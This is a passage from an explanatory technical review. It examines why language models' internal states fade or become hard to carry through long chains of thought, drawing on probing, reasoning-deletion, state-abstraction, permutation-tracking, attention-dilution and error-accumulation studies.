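Their more targeted interventions are better evidence, but the results are mixed. When they removed the error direction during normal generation, accuracy rose by at most 4 percentage points. In the patching experiment, subtracting it raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, which looks like a causal effect. But that experiment was probably very small, because every accuracy reported for the 7B model matches a whole number of problems out of 15. If it did use 15 problems, the model solved only two more.

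### When "lost" would be the right word

To show that a model has lost the goal's location during its reasoning, researchers would have to rule out several other explanations. The table lists a test for each.

| Other explanation | Test | Result that would favour loss |
|---|---|---|
| The form changed | Train fresh linear and nonlinear probes late in the chain | Both stay near the baseline, although they can detect an artificially added signal |
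| The information moved to another layer | Repeat the test at every layer | No layer does better |
| The information moved to another token | Train an attention probe on all positions in the chain | It also stays near the baseline |
| The model can still use it | Interrupt the chain and ask where the goal is | The model answers wrongly |

The researchers should report these results separately for mazes that the model solves, and compare them with the same measurements at the start of the chain. If the probe couldn't recover the goal from a given layer at the start, its failure there later isn't evidence that the model lost the goal.

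The last test needs a second version, because a model that answers correctly after an interruption may have retrieved the goal's location from the prompt. Researchers could block the new question and its answer from attending to the prompt, so that the location has to come from the chain. A model that fails only when the prompt is blocked has lost the location from its reasoning but can still retrieve it from the prompt. If the model fails even with the prompt available, and could answer the same question before it began to reason, then it has lost the ability to use information that is still in its cache.

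## Why would the state fade on problems the model solves?

A state could become less readable in a chain that still ends with the right answer for at least four reasons. The text may already record the state, the model may already have its answer, it may keep only what it needs next, or its training may never have rewarded a readable state. Several of these could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

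### The text already holds the state

If the chain of thought serves as external memory, the state should be readable where the model writes it or looks it up, and less readable in between. Removing or changing the text should also change what the model does.

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, tested how much a model depends on its earlier reasoning in a very long calculation. They had GPT-OSS-120B, a larger relative of the maze model, compute MD5, a standard function that turns any text into a 128-bit code called a digest. The calculation keeps four 32-bit numbers, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and updates them in 64 rounds:

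$$b' = b + \big((a + f + K_i + M_g) \lll s_i\big), \qquad (a,b,c,d) \leftarrow (d,\,b',\,b,\,c)$$

Here $f$ is a mixture of $b$, $c$ and $d$, $K_i$ and $s_i$ are constants for round $i$, and $M_g$ is a piece of the input. $\lll$ rotates the bits to the left, and sums wrap around at $2^{32}$.

Software tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to call them in the right order and pass on the right numbers. Each run took 196 calls: two to start, three in each of 64 rounds, and two to finish. A single wrong bit makes the digest wrong. If each call were 99% reliable and errors were independent, $0.99^{196} \approx 14\%$ of runs would succeed.

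With the model's earlier reasoning in context, 34 runs through the main provider produced a digest, and 21 of those digests (62%) were correct. Another 71 runs looped, stopped early or were abandoned development runs, and counting them as failures lowers the rate to 20%. Through a second provider, only two runs produced a digest, and both were wrong. The most common new error was putting the four numbers in the wrong order after a round. Seven long runs skipped rounds 40 to 47, and none succeeded.

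When Pai and Xian removed the earlier reasoning, success collapsed, although they give no success rate for this condition. GPT-OSS writes its reasoning in a separate channel from its visible messages. When they restored exactly the same text but put it in the visible messages, the model still failed, usually within the first 12 to 24 calls, by looping or finishing too soon.

This is puzzling if the text only stores information, because the tool calls in each round also contain all four numbers, so the model should have had them even without its reasoning. Pai and Xian conclude that the reasoning channel serves as the model's working memory. Alternatively, the model may have learned to treat reasoning and visible messages differently. Visible messages often come at the end of a task, so a context full of them might lead the model to finish early. The experiment can't distinguish between these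 explanations, but in either case, having the state somewhere in the text was not enough.

Many other models manage without their earlier reasoning. In *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on tool-use tasks in which a user makes two to eight requests in a row. They deleted the reasoning from all earlier turns but kept the actions and their results. The table shows how often each model completed the task.

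| Model | Earlier reasoning kept | Earlier reasoning deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8% | 0.5% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 19.2% | 2.7% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1% | 27.8% |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 15.3% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.4% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 40.5% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9% | 4.9% |

Size does not explain the differences, since the three models with 32 billion parameters include both the worst affected and one that hardly changed. Training may matter more. Mouseli and Moayedi point out that Qwen3's standard chat format removes earlier reasoning from the prompt, so these models may have learned to do without it. In 2026, *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* found that Qwen3 models benefited by about 2–5% from keeping earlier reasoning on the same benchmark. That is larger than Li and Jia's estimate for Qwen3-8B,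 but still small. Qwen3-8B also sometimes worked out the deleted steps again, and on one task it made 410 tool calls instead of 6 and still succeeded.

The two deletion experiments also removed different parts of the reasoning. In the experiment shown in the table, the models kept all their reasoning about the current request. The 196 MD5 calls all seem to belong to one request, so Pai and Xian removed reasoning in the middle of a task.

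Old reasoning also matters less once its results exist elsewhere. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (Wang, Luo et al., 2026) studied an agent based on DeepSeek V4 Flash on long office, coding, security and web tasks. In a controlled test, the agent scored 0.872 whether it kept its full reasoning history or only the latest reasoning. It scored 0.760 without the latest reasoning and 0.675 with none. But once it had written the relevant code to disk, clearing the reasoning that followed left its score unchanged at 0.759. When a needed conclusion existed only in their reasoning, agents had to work something out again, reason further or replan in 67.3% of cases, compared with 36.2% when it was also in a file, a tool's output or similar.

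None of these experiments separates the text from the hidden states that the model computed while writing it, because deleting a passage removes both. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, came closer. They let a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters reason in chunks of about 8,000 tokens. After each chunk, they cleared the key-value cache and gave the model a new prompt,

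$$x_\ell = q \oplus y_{\ell-1}[-m:],$$

which contains the question $q$, with about a hundred tokens from the start of the chain, followed by the last $m$ tokens of the previous chunk, about 4,000. The model had to compute all its hidden states again from this text.

After reinforcement learning under these conditions, the model could reason for up to 24,000 tokens and matched or outperformed one trained on ordinary chains of that length. Distilled models with up to 14 billion parameters kept most of their usual performance without this training. The question and recent text were therefore nearly enough to continue these mathematics problems, and little depended on information that existed only in older hidden states.

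However, the text does not have to describe the state in full. In the file-locking task described earlier, Mouseli and Moayedi gave Qwen3-8B reasoning it had written for a version of the task in which a locked file was unlocked. The model then moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases, but never did so with the right reasoning. When they kept the reasoning fixed and changed the file's lock in the history, the move changed in at most two cases. But when they edited only the statements about locks inside the reasoning, just one move changed. An accurate table of all the locks also helped much less than the model's own reasoning. With the table, 32% of attempted moves and deletions broke the rules, compared with 6% with the reasoning and 49% with neither. The model therefore relied more on the plan in the text than on the text's description of the locks.

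Researchers could test this explanation in the maze by blocking attention to every place where the prompt or the chain gives the goal's location or a plan that depends on it. If the model still solved the maze as often as before, it would have to get the information from somewhere else. Surrounding tokens may have copied the information, so rerunning the model on the edited text, as in the chunk experiment, would be a stricter test.

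### The answer comes before the end of the chain

A model may keep writing after it reaches its answer, to check or explain it, and details of the problem could then fade without harm. If so, the state should fade only after the answer has become stable, and earlier on easy problems. Damage to the later steps should also have little effect.

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* measures the effect of damaging each step with a quantity called Normalized Logit Difference Decay (NLDD). The 2026 study begins with the logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. The model's margin is the gap between the best correct token and the best incorrect one, divided by a typical spread of the scores, $S$:

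$$\mathrm{LD} = \frac{\max_{y\ \text{correct}} \ell(y) - \max_{y'\ \text{incorrect}} \ell(y')}{S}$$

The researchers then change one step of a worked solution, for instance from "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32", delete everything after it and measure the margin again:

$$\mathrm{NLDD} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupt}}}{|\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}}|} \times 100$$

If the margin falls from 4 to 2, NLDD is 50%. If it rises from 4 to 6, NLDD is −50%, which means the damaged solution made the model more confident in the correct answer.

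They applied this to three ordinary instruction-tuned models with 6.7 to 9 billion parameters, using 100 problems each in arithmetic, logic and bracket matching. They call the step with the largest average effect the reasoning horizon, $k^*$, and report that it falls 70–85% of the way through the chain. Later steps had little or negative effect.

The evidence for that range is weaker than it sounds. The paper's step counts put the horizon anywhere from step 5 of 8, in arithmetic, to step 16 of 16, in logic problems with two of the models. In those two cases, no steps come after the horizon, so they can't show that later steps matter less. And since $k^*$ is defined as the step where the effect peaks, later steps must have smaller effects. The useful finding is that the paper puts those effects below 20% of the peak.

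Deleting later steps also makes the result hard to interpret, as the researchers acknowledge. When they damage a late step, the earlier ones remain intact, so the model may be able to work out the answer from them when it has to respond. This would show that the early steps are enough to reach the answer, but not that the model had already reached it. The worked solutions were also short and had a fixed format, unlike the long chains of thought that reasoning models produce.

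One of the three models, Gemma-2-9B, got 99% of the logic problems right with an average NLDD of −52.5%, so it didn't need the written steps there. On the bracket problems, probes read the current depth of open brackets with 82% accuracy, but the model solved none of the problems. In the maze experiment, the map faded although most moves were correct. Together, these results suggest that a readable state is neither necessary nor sufficient for success. The bracket result is only weak evidence, though, because each step of the worked solution states the depth just before the position that the probe reads, as in "stack depth is 2", so the probe could have picked up the number from the text. The patching experiments by Mehrafarin and colleagues are better evidence that useful information can survive in a failed attempt, because states from failed chains often led to the correct answer.

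Evidence on when models reach their answers is mixed. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that linear probes could predict from the first few tokens of a chain whether it would end correctly, and that this signal stayed stable after controlling for problem difficulty. But as explained earlier, predicting success doesn't show that the model already has its answer. *Reasoning Theater* found more direct evidence, since its probes could often read the final answer to easy questions before any reasoning. In the group conversations studied by Mendi and Bent, however, the decision became readable only at the end of the chain, and cutting the chain in half often changed it. Han and colleagues also caution that a probe that reads an answer early may be detecting the option the model is about to mention.

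This explanation fits the maze results fairly well, because the model had usually chosen its move by the second reading of the map. It fits the deduction task less well, because there the answer itself became harder to read, even though the model still had to write it at the end. The model would have to retrieve the answer from an earlier position or from the text.

A stronger test would force the model to answer at regular intervals and probe its state at the same points. If, on problems the model went on to solve, the state often faded before the forced answer stopped changing, early answers could not be the main reason for the fading.

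### The model keeps only what it needs next

Even a model that is still working on a problem may not need every detail of it. Before the agent moves up, the model has to represent that (1,1) is open, but not whether (3,2) is. It could keep the information it needs for its next steps while the rest fades.

The idea that language models keep such partial descriptions comes from *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (Li, Cao and Cheung, 2024), which borrows a theory of state abstraction from reinforcement learning. An abstraction $\phi$ groups situations by ignoring some differences between them, and its type depends on which differences it may ignore.

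The most detailed type they consider, a world-irrelevant abstraction, preserves how the world works. If $\phi(s_1) = \phi(s_2)$, then every action $a$ must bring the same reward in both situations and lead to each group of next situations with the same probability:

$$R(s_1,a) = R(s_2,a), \qquad \sum_{s' \in \phi^{-1}(x')} T(s' \mid s_1,a) = \sum_{s' \in \phi^{-1}(x')} T(s' \mid s_2,a)$$

Here $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of reaching situation $s'$, and $x'$ is any group. A $Q^*$-irrelevant abstraction preserves only the long-term value of each action, $Q^*(s_1,a) = Q^*(s_2,a)$. A $\pi^*$-irrelevant abstraction preserves only the best action, $\pi^*(s_1) = \pi^*(s_2)$.

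In the example maze, the first type would keep the layout. The second could reduce the maze to "three moves if you start up, five if you start down, and walls on both sides". The third could reduce it to "up". Each reduction removes information that a probe for the whole map is meant to detect.

Li, Cao and Cheung designed a task called RePlace to find out which type language models use. In the task, an agent moves objects between containers until they match a target arrangement. A prompt describes the starting arrangement, the target and any actions so far, and the model writes the remaining actions. The researchers then used small neural probes to read facts from the model's last hidden state. These included facts from the full description, such as which objects are in a distant box, and facts that matter for the plan, such as which object to handle next. They scored each probe by how far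 it beat random guessing.

Fine-tuning raised the rate at which Llama2-13B reached the target from 3% to 88%, and Mistral's from 2% to 92%. Models that did reasonably well, through fine-tuning or better pre-training, tended to keep the facts that mattered for the goal rather than a general description of the world. Models that performed close to chance kept neither well.

The choice of task matters because in some games the different types of abstraction are nearly the same. In the board game Othello, the set of legal moves reveals most of the board. Finding the board with a probe in a model trained to predict legal moves is therefore weak evidence that the model keeps more information than it needs. Mazes are a better test because many different layouts have the same best move.

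RePlace is evidence about what successful models keep, but not about fading, because its models wrote actions without a chain of thought and it compared kinds of information rather than early and late positions. The maze experiment does compare over time, and its results fit this explanation, since the next move became easier to read while the layout faded.

More recently, *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (Christensen, Ray and colleagues, 2026) tested what a model retains of a programming task after reading it. Each model read the task description followed by a short standard instruction. The researchers then blocked its attention to the description, so it had to write the program from the information already stored at the later tokens. The strongest of 26 models still solved many of the problems.

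The models kept less than the full text. In one version, the prompt contained an example program, and the model had to write the same function. With the example visible, Gemma-4-31B copied it exactly in 39 of 40 cases. With the example blocked, it never produced an exact copy, but 31 of its 40 programs still worked, so it had kept what the program does but not the exact wording. In another test, the prompt also asked for details such as particular variable names or comments. The model followed all of these requests when it could see the description. With the description blocked, it more often missed the requests that mattered less to the computation, so it normally seems to reread these when it needs them.

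*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) supports a related claim about text, that a short, task-specific record can be useful. It describes programs that learn to reduce an agent's long history to a few variables, such as its location, what it is carrying and which places it has searched, and to discard observations once they have updated these variables. Hiding a group of variables significantly lowered success for seven of the eight groups, by up to 36.1 percentage points. The experiment involved no probes and is not evidence that models make such records in their hidden states.

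A model can discard information safely only if it can predict what it will need. *Trace as State* (2026) makes this point in a theoretical analysis of systems that read a sequence once, in order. Such a system may have to remember much more when the question comes last than when it comes first, because a question given first lets it track only the one relevant state. In the maze, the model has its task throughout, so it can drop details. Those details would be more useful to keep if someone could ask about any cell at any moment.

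Researchers could test this by giving a model the same mazes with two sets of instructions, one asking only for the next move and the other warning that a question about a random cell will follow the reasoning. If the model keeps what it expects to need, it should retain more of the map under the second set. Within a single chain, a wall should also be most readable shortly before the model considers a route past it. If distant walls and relevant ones faded at the same rate, that would be evidence against this explanation.

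### Training rewards the answer

The last explanation concerns why a model would learn to keep a readable state at all. Aghajohari and colleagues give the standard objective for training a reasoning model with reinforcement learning:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big]$$

The model $\pi_\theta$ receives a problem $x$ and writes a response $y$, and the reward $R$ depends on whether a checker accepts the result. The second term discourages the model from giving text probabilities too far from those of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Neither term depends directly on hidden states. Two models that write the same text with the same probabilities get the same score, even if a probe can read the maze from one but not the other. Distillation has the same gap because it also scores only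 the text.

This argument implies only that the state can fade. A model might still keep a readable state because doing so helps it find the answer. The argument also predicts that the state should persist when the task requires it, and that a model with an easier alternative may not keep it.

Christensen and colleagues found this pattern in a small artificial experiment. They trained transformers on sequences of symbols, each of which followed one of three hidden rules. Some models could attend only to the current token and the seven before it, while others could attend to the whole sequence. Both kinds predicted the next token almost equally well. The researchers then blocked attention to the part of the sequence that revealed the rule, leaving only a few blank tokens after it. The models with short attention had stored the rule at the blank tokens, and the researchers could alter the predictions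 by changing it there. The models with full attention had not stored the rule there, and the estimated probability they gave to the correct rule was one third, no better than chance.

The models with full attention didn't need to carry the rule forward, because they could always look back. They also had half as many layers, and neither kind of model learned to reason, so this is only an analogy for a long chain of thought. But it clearly shows that equally good predictions can come with very different amounts of readable state. The chunk experiment by Aghajohari and colleagues made a similar change. The reward still depended on the result, but the model could no longer see most of its earlier text, and it learned to write what it needed near the end of each chunk.

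Reasoning training could also have the opposite effect. In an appendix, Christensen and colleagues conjecture that it encourages models to keep a persistent task state. They divide the model's internal state at time $t$ into two parts,

$$Z_t \approx Z_{\text{task}} \oplus Z_{\text{work},t},$$

where $Z_{\text{task}}$ represents what the model has to do and stays the same, while $Z_{\text{work},t}$ holds the current calculation and keeps changing. A model that reasons for thousands of tokens has to respect the original instructions throughout. As the text grows, the few tokens that contain those instructions also have to compete with more and more others for attention. A model that carried the task forward internally would depend less on finding them again, so training on long chains might reward it for doing so.

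If the conjecture is right, reasoning models should keep information about the task readable for longer than other models do, even at tokens that have little to do with the task. Christensen and colleagues did not test this, because they used only models without reasoning. They found that instruction-tuned models performed better than models that were only pre-trained when both lost access to the task description. This suggests that later training can strengthen such a state, but the two groups needed different prompts, and the tuned models had probably seen more code.

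The conjecture concerns different information from the finding that the answer faded most in strong reasoning models on the deduction task, so the two need not conflict. Neither the deduction probes nor the maze probes tested for the instruction itself, such as "find the shortest route to G". A model could keep that instruction readable throughout while information about individual walls faded.

Researchers could test the two views by comparing a base model with a version of it trained to reason. Both models would read the same long chains, so that differences in the text could not affect the result. Researchers would train new probes at each position for the instruction and for details such as the walls. If the instruction stayed readable for longer in the reasoning model, that would support the conjecture, whether or not the walls did too. If the instruction faded at least as fast in the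 reasoning model, while the model still followed it, reasoning training would not be strengthening a persistent task state that these probes can read.

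## What makes a state hard to carry through a long chain?

A model may also fail to keep a state it still needs. It computes each token with a fixed number of layers, and only the chosen token is fed back to the first layer. As the chain grows, attention has to find the relevant text among more tokens, and errors can build up. Researchers have measured how errors grow with length in large reasoning models, though mainly from the models' written output. Evidence for the other mechanisms comes mostly from theory, small transformers and ordinary language models.

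### A fixed number of layers

Suppose three objects stand in the order A B C. Swapping the first two gives B A C, and then swapping the last two gives B C A. Making the same two swaps in reverse order gives C A B, so the order of the swaps matters. Researchers call the task of working out the arrangement after a series of swaps permutation tracking. With five or more objects, it is a useful test because many other state-tracking problems reduce to it.

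A person following a list of swaps would probably update the order after each one. A transformer that reads the list without writing anything can do this for only a limited number of swaps. Each layer can use only what lower layers computed at earlier positions, so each update has to happen at least one layer above the previous update. Handling 100 swaps this way would take about 100 layers.

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) found that small models learn a quicker method. They trained Pythia and GPT-2 models to predict the order of three or five objects after each of 100 rearrangements, without a chain of thought. The models consistently learned one of two algorithms.

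The associative algorithm combines neighbouring rearrangements, then combines the results, and so on. This works because two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement. "Swap the first two, then the last two", for instance, moves the first object to the end. After $\ell$ layers, the hidden state at position $t$ summarises the last $2^\ell$ rearrangements:

$$h_{t,\ell} = a_{t-2^\ell+1} \cdots a_t$$

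Seven layers are therefore enough for 100 rearrangements, since $2^7 = 128$.

In the parity-associative algorithm, the model first computes whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which takes only a few layers. Three objects have six possible orders, and an odd number of swaps from A B C can lead to only three of them (B A C, A C B and C B A). The model then finds the right one by combining rearrangements in groups, as in the first algorithm.

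The evidence comes from probes and from replacing hidden states. In both kinds of model, a probe's accuracy at reading the order rose roughly exponentially from layer to layer, as expected if the models were grouping rearrangements. Li, Guo and Andreas found no sign that any model went through the rearrangements one at a time. They caution that matching these patterns is necessary but not sufficient for a model to be using the algorithm. Both kinds of model were accurate up to about the length they had trained on, and beyond that their accuracy dropped steeply.

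These models rebuild the state at each position from the list of changes, so probe results can be misleading. In a model that follows the associative algorithm exactly, a probe on the fourth layer could read the order after up to 16 rearrangements but would fail after more than that. The drop in probe accuracy would look as if the model was losing track of the order, even though the last layers still had it right.

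Grouping also has limits. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track every rearrangement of five objects over sequences of any length. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts changes of state into four classes, from easiest to hardest:

| Type of change | Example |
|---|---|
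| Set a value once | Let x = 4 |
| Overwrite a value | x = 4, and later x = 2 |
| Change a value based on itself | x = x + 5 |
| Exchange values | Swap x and y |

Recent models from the Gemini, Claude and GPT families handled the first two classes well. They got worse on the other two as the sequences grew, and their accuracy was close to zero on the hardest problems. A model that writes down each new state needs to make only one update at a time, so these failures don't show that the models had too few layers.

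### Writing each state down

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, tested this directly by training small GPT-2-like models to write the state after every update. The prompt lists the updates $m_1, \dots, m_n$, and the model writes the states $q_1, \dots, q_n$. Each state follows from the previous one and the next update:

$$q_i = \delta(q_{i-1}, m_i)$$

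Each of the three tasks had 60 possible states. In the hardest, the updates were rearrangements of five objects. Models that wrote down their states became nearly perfect on sequences 100 times as long as their number of layers. Standard transformers without written states failed on long sequences, and so did models that produced blank "pause" tokens. Pause tokens give a model more positions to compute with but record nothing, so the improvement came from the written states rather than the extra computation.

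The researchers then looked for the parts of the model that compute each new state. Attention heads bring the next update $m_i$ to the position of the previous state $q_{i-1}$, and the MLPs in the last few layers combine the two. In the layer that contributed most, the researchers could match 90% of the neurons to a particular state. The same neurons became active whenever an update and a previous state led to the same result, regardless of what had come before. So these transformers do track the state, and the text holds it between updates.

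The models can also take a few steps without writing them out. When the training chains left out some states at random, probes at a single position could read the next three states. A model that skips a state in its text may therefore still be computing it.

Even when models wrote the states down, their accuracy fell on sequences longer than those they had trained on. Models trained on up to 20 updates got 99% of sequences right at length 20, 87% at 22, 24% at 24 and none at 30. Each step requires the same calculation at every length, so too few layers can't be the cause. The models may have failed to pick out the right update in a longer list, but Zhang, Du and colleagues do not identify the cause.

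### Only the token returns to the first layer

Text is also a narrow channel. If a model chooses from about 200,000 tokens, each choice can carry at most

$$\log_2 200{,}000 \approx 17.6 \text{ bits}.$$

A hidden state of 2,880 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 46,080 bits. Describing an 11×11 maze with four types of cell could take up to 242 bits, which is at least 14 tokens in an ideal code. Ordinary notation, with one token per cell, takes 121 tokens.

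When the model picks a token, the rest of the hidden state remains available to later tokens through the cached keys and values. But if a result first appears in the output of layer 20, later tokens can use it only from layer 21 upwards. To start a new series of calculations with that result at the first layer, the model has to write it out as a token.

This bottleneck therefore matters most for a state that changes many times, such as the agent's imagined position in the maze. It matters much less for the walls and the goal, because the prompt's vectors stay fixed and available throughout.

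Choosing a token also reduces a probability distribution to a single option. Suppose the model gives "up" a probability of 60% and "right" 40%, and then writes "up". The first layer at the next step receives only "up". Higher layers can still access traces of the alternative in the cache, but the text doesn't show how close the choice was.

Aghajohari and colleagues came closest to testing this on reasoning models. They cleared the cache after each chunk of reasoning, and accuracy in mathematics mostly held up. It is still unclear how often a large reasoning model fails because it did not write down something it had computed.

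### More text to search

Information in the text or the cache helps only if attention finds it. Suppose that one of $n$ tokens is relevant, and that its attention score is higher than that of every other token by $\Delta$. If all the other tokens have equal scores, the softmax formula given earlier reduces to

$$w = \frac{e^\Delta}{e^\Delta + n - 1},$$

where $w$ is the weight on the relevant token. With $\Delta = 8$, the weight is 0.75 among 1,000 tokens and 0.09 among 30,000. Nothing about the relevant token has changed, but the many small weights on the other tokens now add up to 0.91.

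To keep a weight of 0.75 among 30,000 tokens, the head needs

$$\Delta = \ln(3 \times 29{,}999) \approx 11.4.$$

The required advantage grows only with the logarithm of the length, so 30 times as many tokens requires an increase of about 3.4. A model trained on long texts could learn to produce that increase. It could also learn heads that attend mainly to recent tokens, or that give whole classes of irrelevant tokens very low scores. Because models could compensate for dilution in these ways, the formula can't predict how much it will affect any real model.

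Later layers could still pick out the relevant token's value when its weight is low. Even at 0.09, the token has about 3,000 times the weight of any other single token. If the other tokens' values are unrelated to one another, they may largely cancel out in the mixture.

The equal-scores assumption can also understate the problem, because a few similar tokens can take more weight from the relevant token than thousands of irrelevant ones. In the example with 1,000 tokens, a single competitor with the same score as the relevant token cuts the relevant token's weight from 0.75 to 0.43. A long chain about a maze contains many positions, and "(1,2)" from an abandoned route may look much like the agent's current position. Such outdated states could be harder to ignore than ordinary filler.

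### Errors that build up

If a model gets each step right with a probability of 99%, and the errors are independent, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

With 99.9% accuracy per step, the figure is 0.90, so small improvements in reliability make a large difference over a long chain.

This calculation assumes that every step has the same error rate, whatever happened before it. Real errors may be concentrated in certain problems. If 90% of chains never go wrong and the other 10% have an error rate of 10% per step, the average accuracy per step is still 99%, but about 90% of chains reach step 100 without an error.

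To get from error-free chains to correct answers, one also has to assume that no error is ever repaired. Suppose that the model moves from a correct state to a wrong one with probability $e$ at each step, and from a wrong state back to a correct one with probability $r$. The probability $p_t$ that the state is correct then follows

$$p_{t+1} = (1-e)\,p_t + r\,(1-p_t),$$

and settles at $r/(e+r)$. With $e = 0.01$ and $r = 0.1$, it settles at 91%, however long the chain becomes. Without any correction, it would fall to 37% after 100 steps and keep falling.

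*Limited Reasoning Space* (2026) uses a model in which each step passes on its errors to the next. If $\delta_t$ is the distance from the ideal course at step $t$, then

$$\delta_{t+1} \approx A_t\,\delta_t + \xi_t,$$

where $\xi_t$ is new noise and the matrix $A_t$ describes what the step does to the existing error. With a single number in place of the matrix, the effect is easy to see. If $A = 1.05$, every old error grows by 5% at each step and the chain eventually goes far off course. If $A = 0.9$, old errors shrink, and the variance settles at about 5.3 times that of the noise in one step. The outcome depends mainly on whether the model's reasoning amplifies or reduces its mistakes, and the equation alone can't settle that.

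Some theoretical arguments exclude correction from the start. Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, derives an exponential decline in a model's advantage at telling a correct conclusion from its negation:

$$\rho(L) < \rho_0\, e^{-\gamma L}$$

Here $L$ is the length of the chain. The proof assumes that the chain follows a single path without backtracking and receives no outside information that could remove the accumulated uncertainty. It also assumes that each step makes correct and incorrect chains harder to tell apart by at least a fixed factor, which implies exponential decline almost directly. But a reasoning model can go back and check its work, and it can still refer to the unchanged prompt. The theorem therefore describes what would happen without correction, and a real chain of thought may not decline this way.

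Zhang, Du and colleagues found that training can help a model continue correctly after a wrong state. When they replaced the previous state in the text with a wrong one, their small model's accuracy at the next step fell to 1.7%. Errors further back had almost no effect, because the model used only the latest state. They then trained a model on chains that contained such errors, and its accuracy with a wrong previous state was 89.6%.

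In the second model, probes could still decode the correct previous state through most layers, even though the text gave a different one. The researchers propose that the model recovered by retrieving the correct state from hidden states it had computed and cached at the previous step.

Reasoning models also correct themselves, as Zhou and colleagues found when they inserted false statements into a small model's chains. Multiplying the success rates of individual steps can therefore greatly underestimate how often a long chain succeeds.

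### A limit at 19 to 31 steps?

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *The Deterministic Horizon* that dilution makes the error rate itself rise during a chain. They tested twelve models, including the reasoning models o3, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. In the main task, a model had to put 8, 12 or 16 items into a given order by swapping neighbours. Any list of swaps that produced the right order counted as correct, and they measured difficulty by the smallest number of swaps needed.

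GPT-4o solved 78% of the problems that needed 10 swaps and 34% of those that needed 30. If every swap had the same chance of an error, these results would imply error rates of about 2.5% and 3.5% per swap, so a constant rate does not fit both. Guo and colleagues instead let the error rate grow in a straight line:

$$\epsilon(d) = \epsilon_0 + \gamma \frac{d}{L_{\text{eff}}}$$

Here $d$ is the position in the chain, $\epsilon_0$ is the starting error rate, and $\gamma/L_{\text{eff}}$ is how much the rate rises per step. For GPT-4o, the fitted rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step. The chance of completing $m$ steps without an error is then at most

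$$\exp\left(-m\epsilon_0 - \frac{\gamma\, m(m+1)}{2L_{\text{eff}}}\right).$$

At $m = 22$, this is $e^{-0.44-0.25} \approx 0.50$. With a constant error rate of 2%, it would take about 35 steps to fall to 0.50.

Measured accuracy fell to 50% at 19 to 31 swaps, depending on the model. Qwen2.5-7B reached that point at 19 swaps, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 at 29, and o3-mini at 31. The reasoning models ran at medium effort, so their limits could be higher. The newest model in the paper, Claude Opus 4.5, dates from late 2025, and later models may handle more swaps.

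The fall in accuracy is well documented, but the evidence that dilution causes it is weak. The researchers measured the entropy of attention, which is higher when a model spreads its attention over more tokens:

$$\mathcal{H} = -\sum_s a_{t,s} \log_2 a_{t,s}$$

In five open-weight models, attention entropy rose steadily during the chain and was negatively correlated with accuracy (−0.68 to −0.74). But entropy and accuracy both change with chain length, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Some rise in entropy is also inevitable as there are more tokens to attend to. None of the five was a specialised reasoning model, so the measurements do not show how attention behaved in o3 or DeepSeek-R1.

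The rise was also small. The slowest increase was 0.023 bits per step, from a typical starting value of about 4.2 bits. Over 30 steps, that is like going from attention spread evenly over 18 tokens to attention spread evenly over 30. The researchers estimate that the rise accounts for only about 11% of the growth in the error rate. They attribute the rest to falling attention to the tokens that hold the state, but they did not measure that separately.

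Using estimated figures for GPT-4o's architecture, they also calculate that attention could distinguish about $2^{18{,}425}$ states, which is equivalent to 18,425 bits. An ordering of 16 items needs only $\log_2 16! \approx 44.3$ bits. They conclude that attention has enough total capacity and that the difficulty is retrieving the right information at each step.

The apparent rise in the error rate has other possible explanations. The error formula refers to positions in the model's own chain, but the researchers tested it against the minimum number of swaps needed to solve the puzzle. If models make more unnecessary swaps on harder puzzles, a constant error rate per actual swap could look like a rising one. The task also requires a model to choose the swaps, not just track their effects. Of the failed chains the researchers analysed, 35% mixed up parts of the state, 27% misapplied an operation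 and 21% stopped too early.

The revised version of the paper weakens its main theorem to a necessary condition. If errors follow the formula, a model cannot produce error-free chains beyond the threshold with the chosen probability. The revision no longer applies this limit directly to final answers, because a model can write down a wrong intermediate order and still list swaps that lead to the target. The researchers fitted the error rates to the accuracy curve, so the close match is not independent evidence for the theory.

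To test whether better training would remove the limit, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 chains of the ideal length. Accuracy on puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps rose by only 0.9 percentage points. Telling models the right number of steps raised accuracy by an average of 5.7 points, but they still failed most puzzles of this length. The researchers interpret the small effect of fine-tuning as a sign of an architectural limit, but one 8-billion-parameter model and one modest dataset are weak support for such a general claim.

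Other experiments suggest that about 30 steps is not a fixed limit. The small transformers trained by Zhang, Du and colleagues tracked rearrangements of five objects for at least 100 updates when they wrote down each state. GPT-OSS-120B sometimes completed all 64 rounds of MD5, although with help from software tools. The range of 19 to 31 is better understood as where particular models became unreliable on particular tasks.

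### Models that update a state directly

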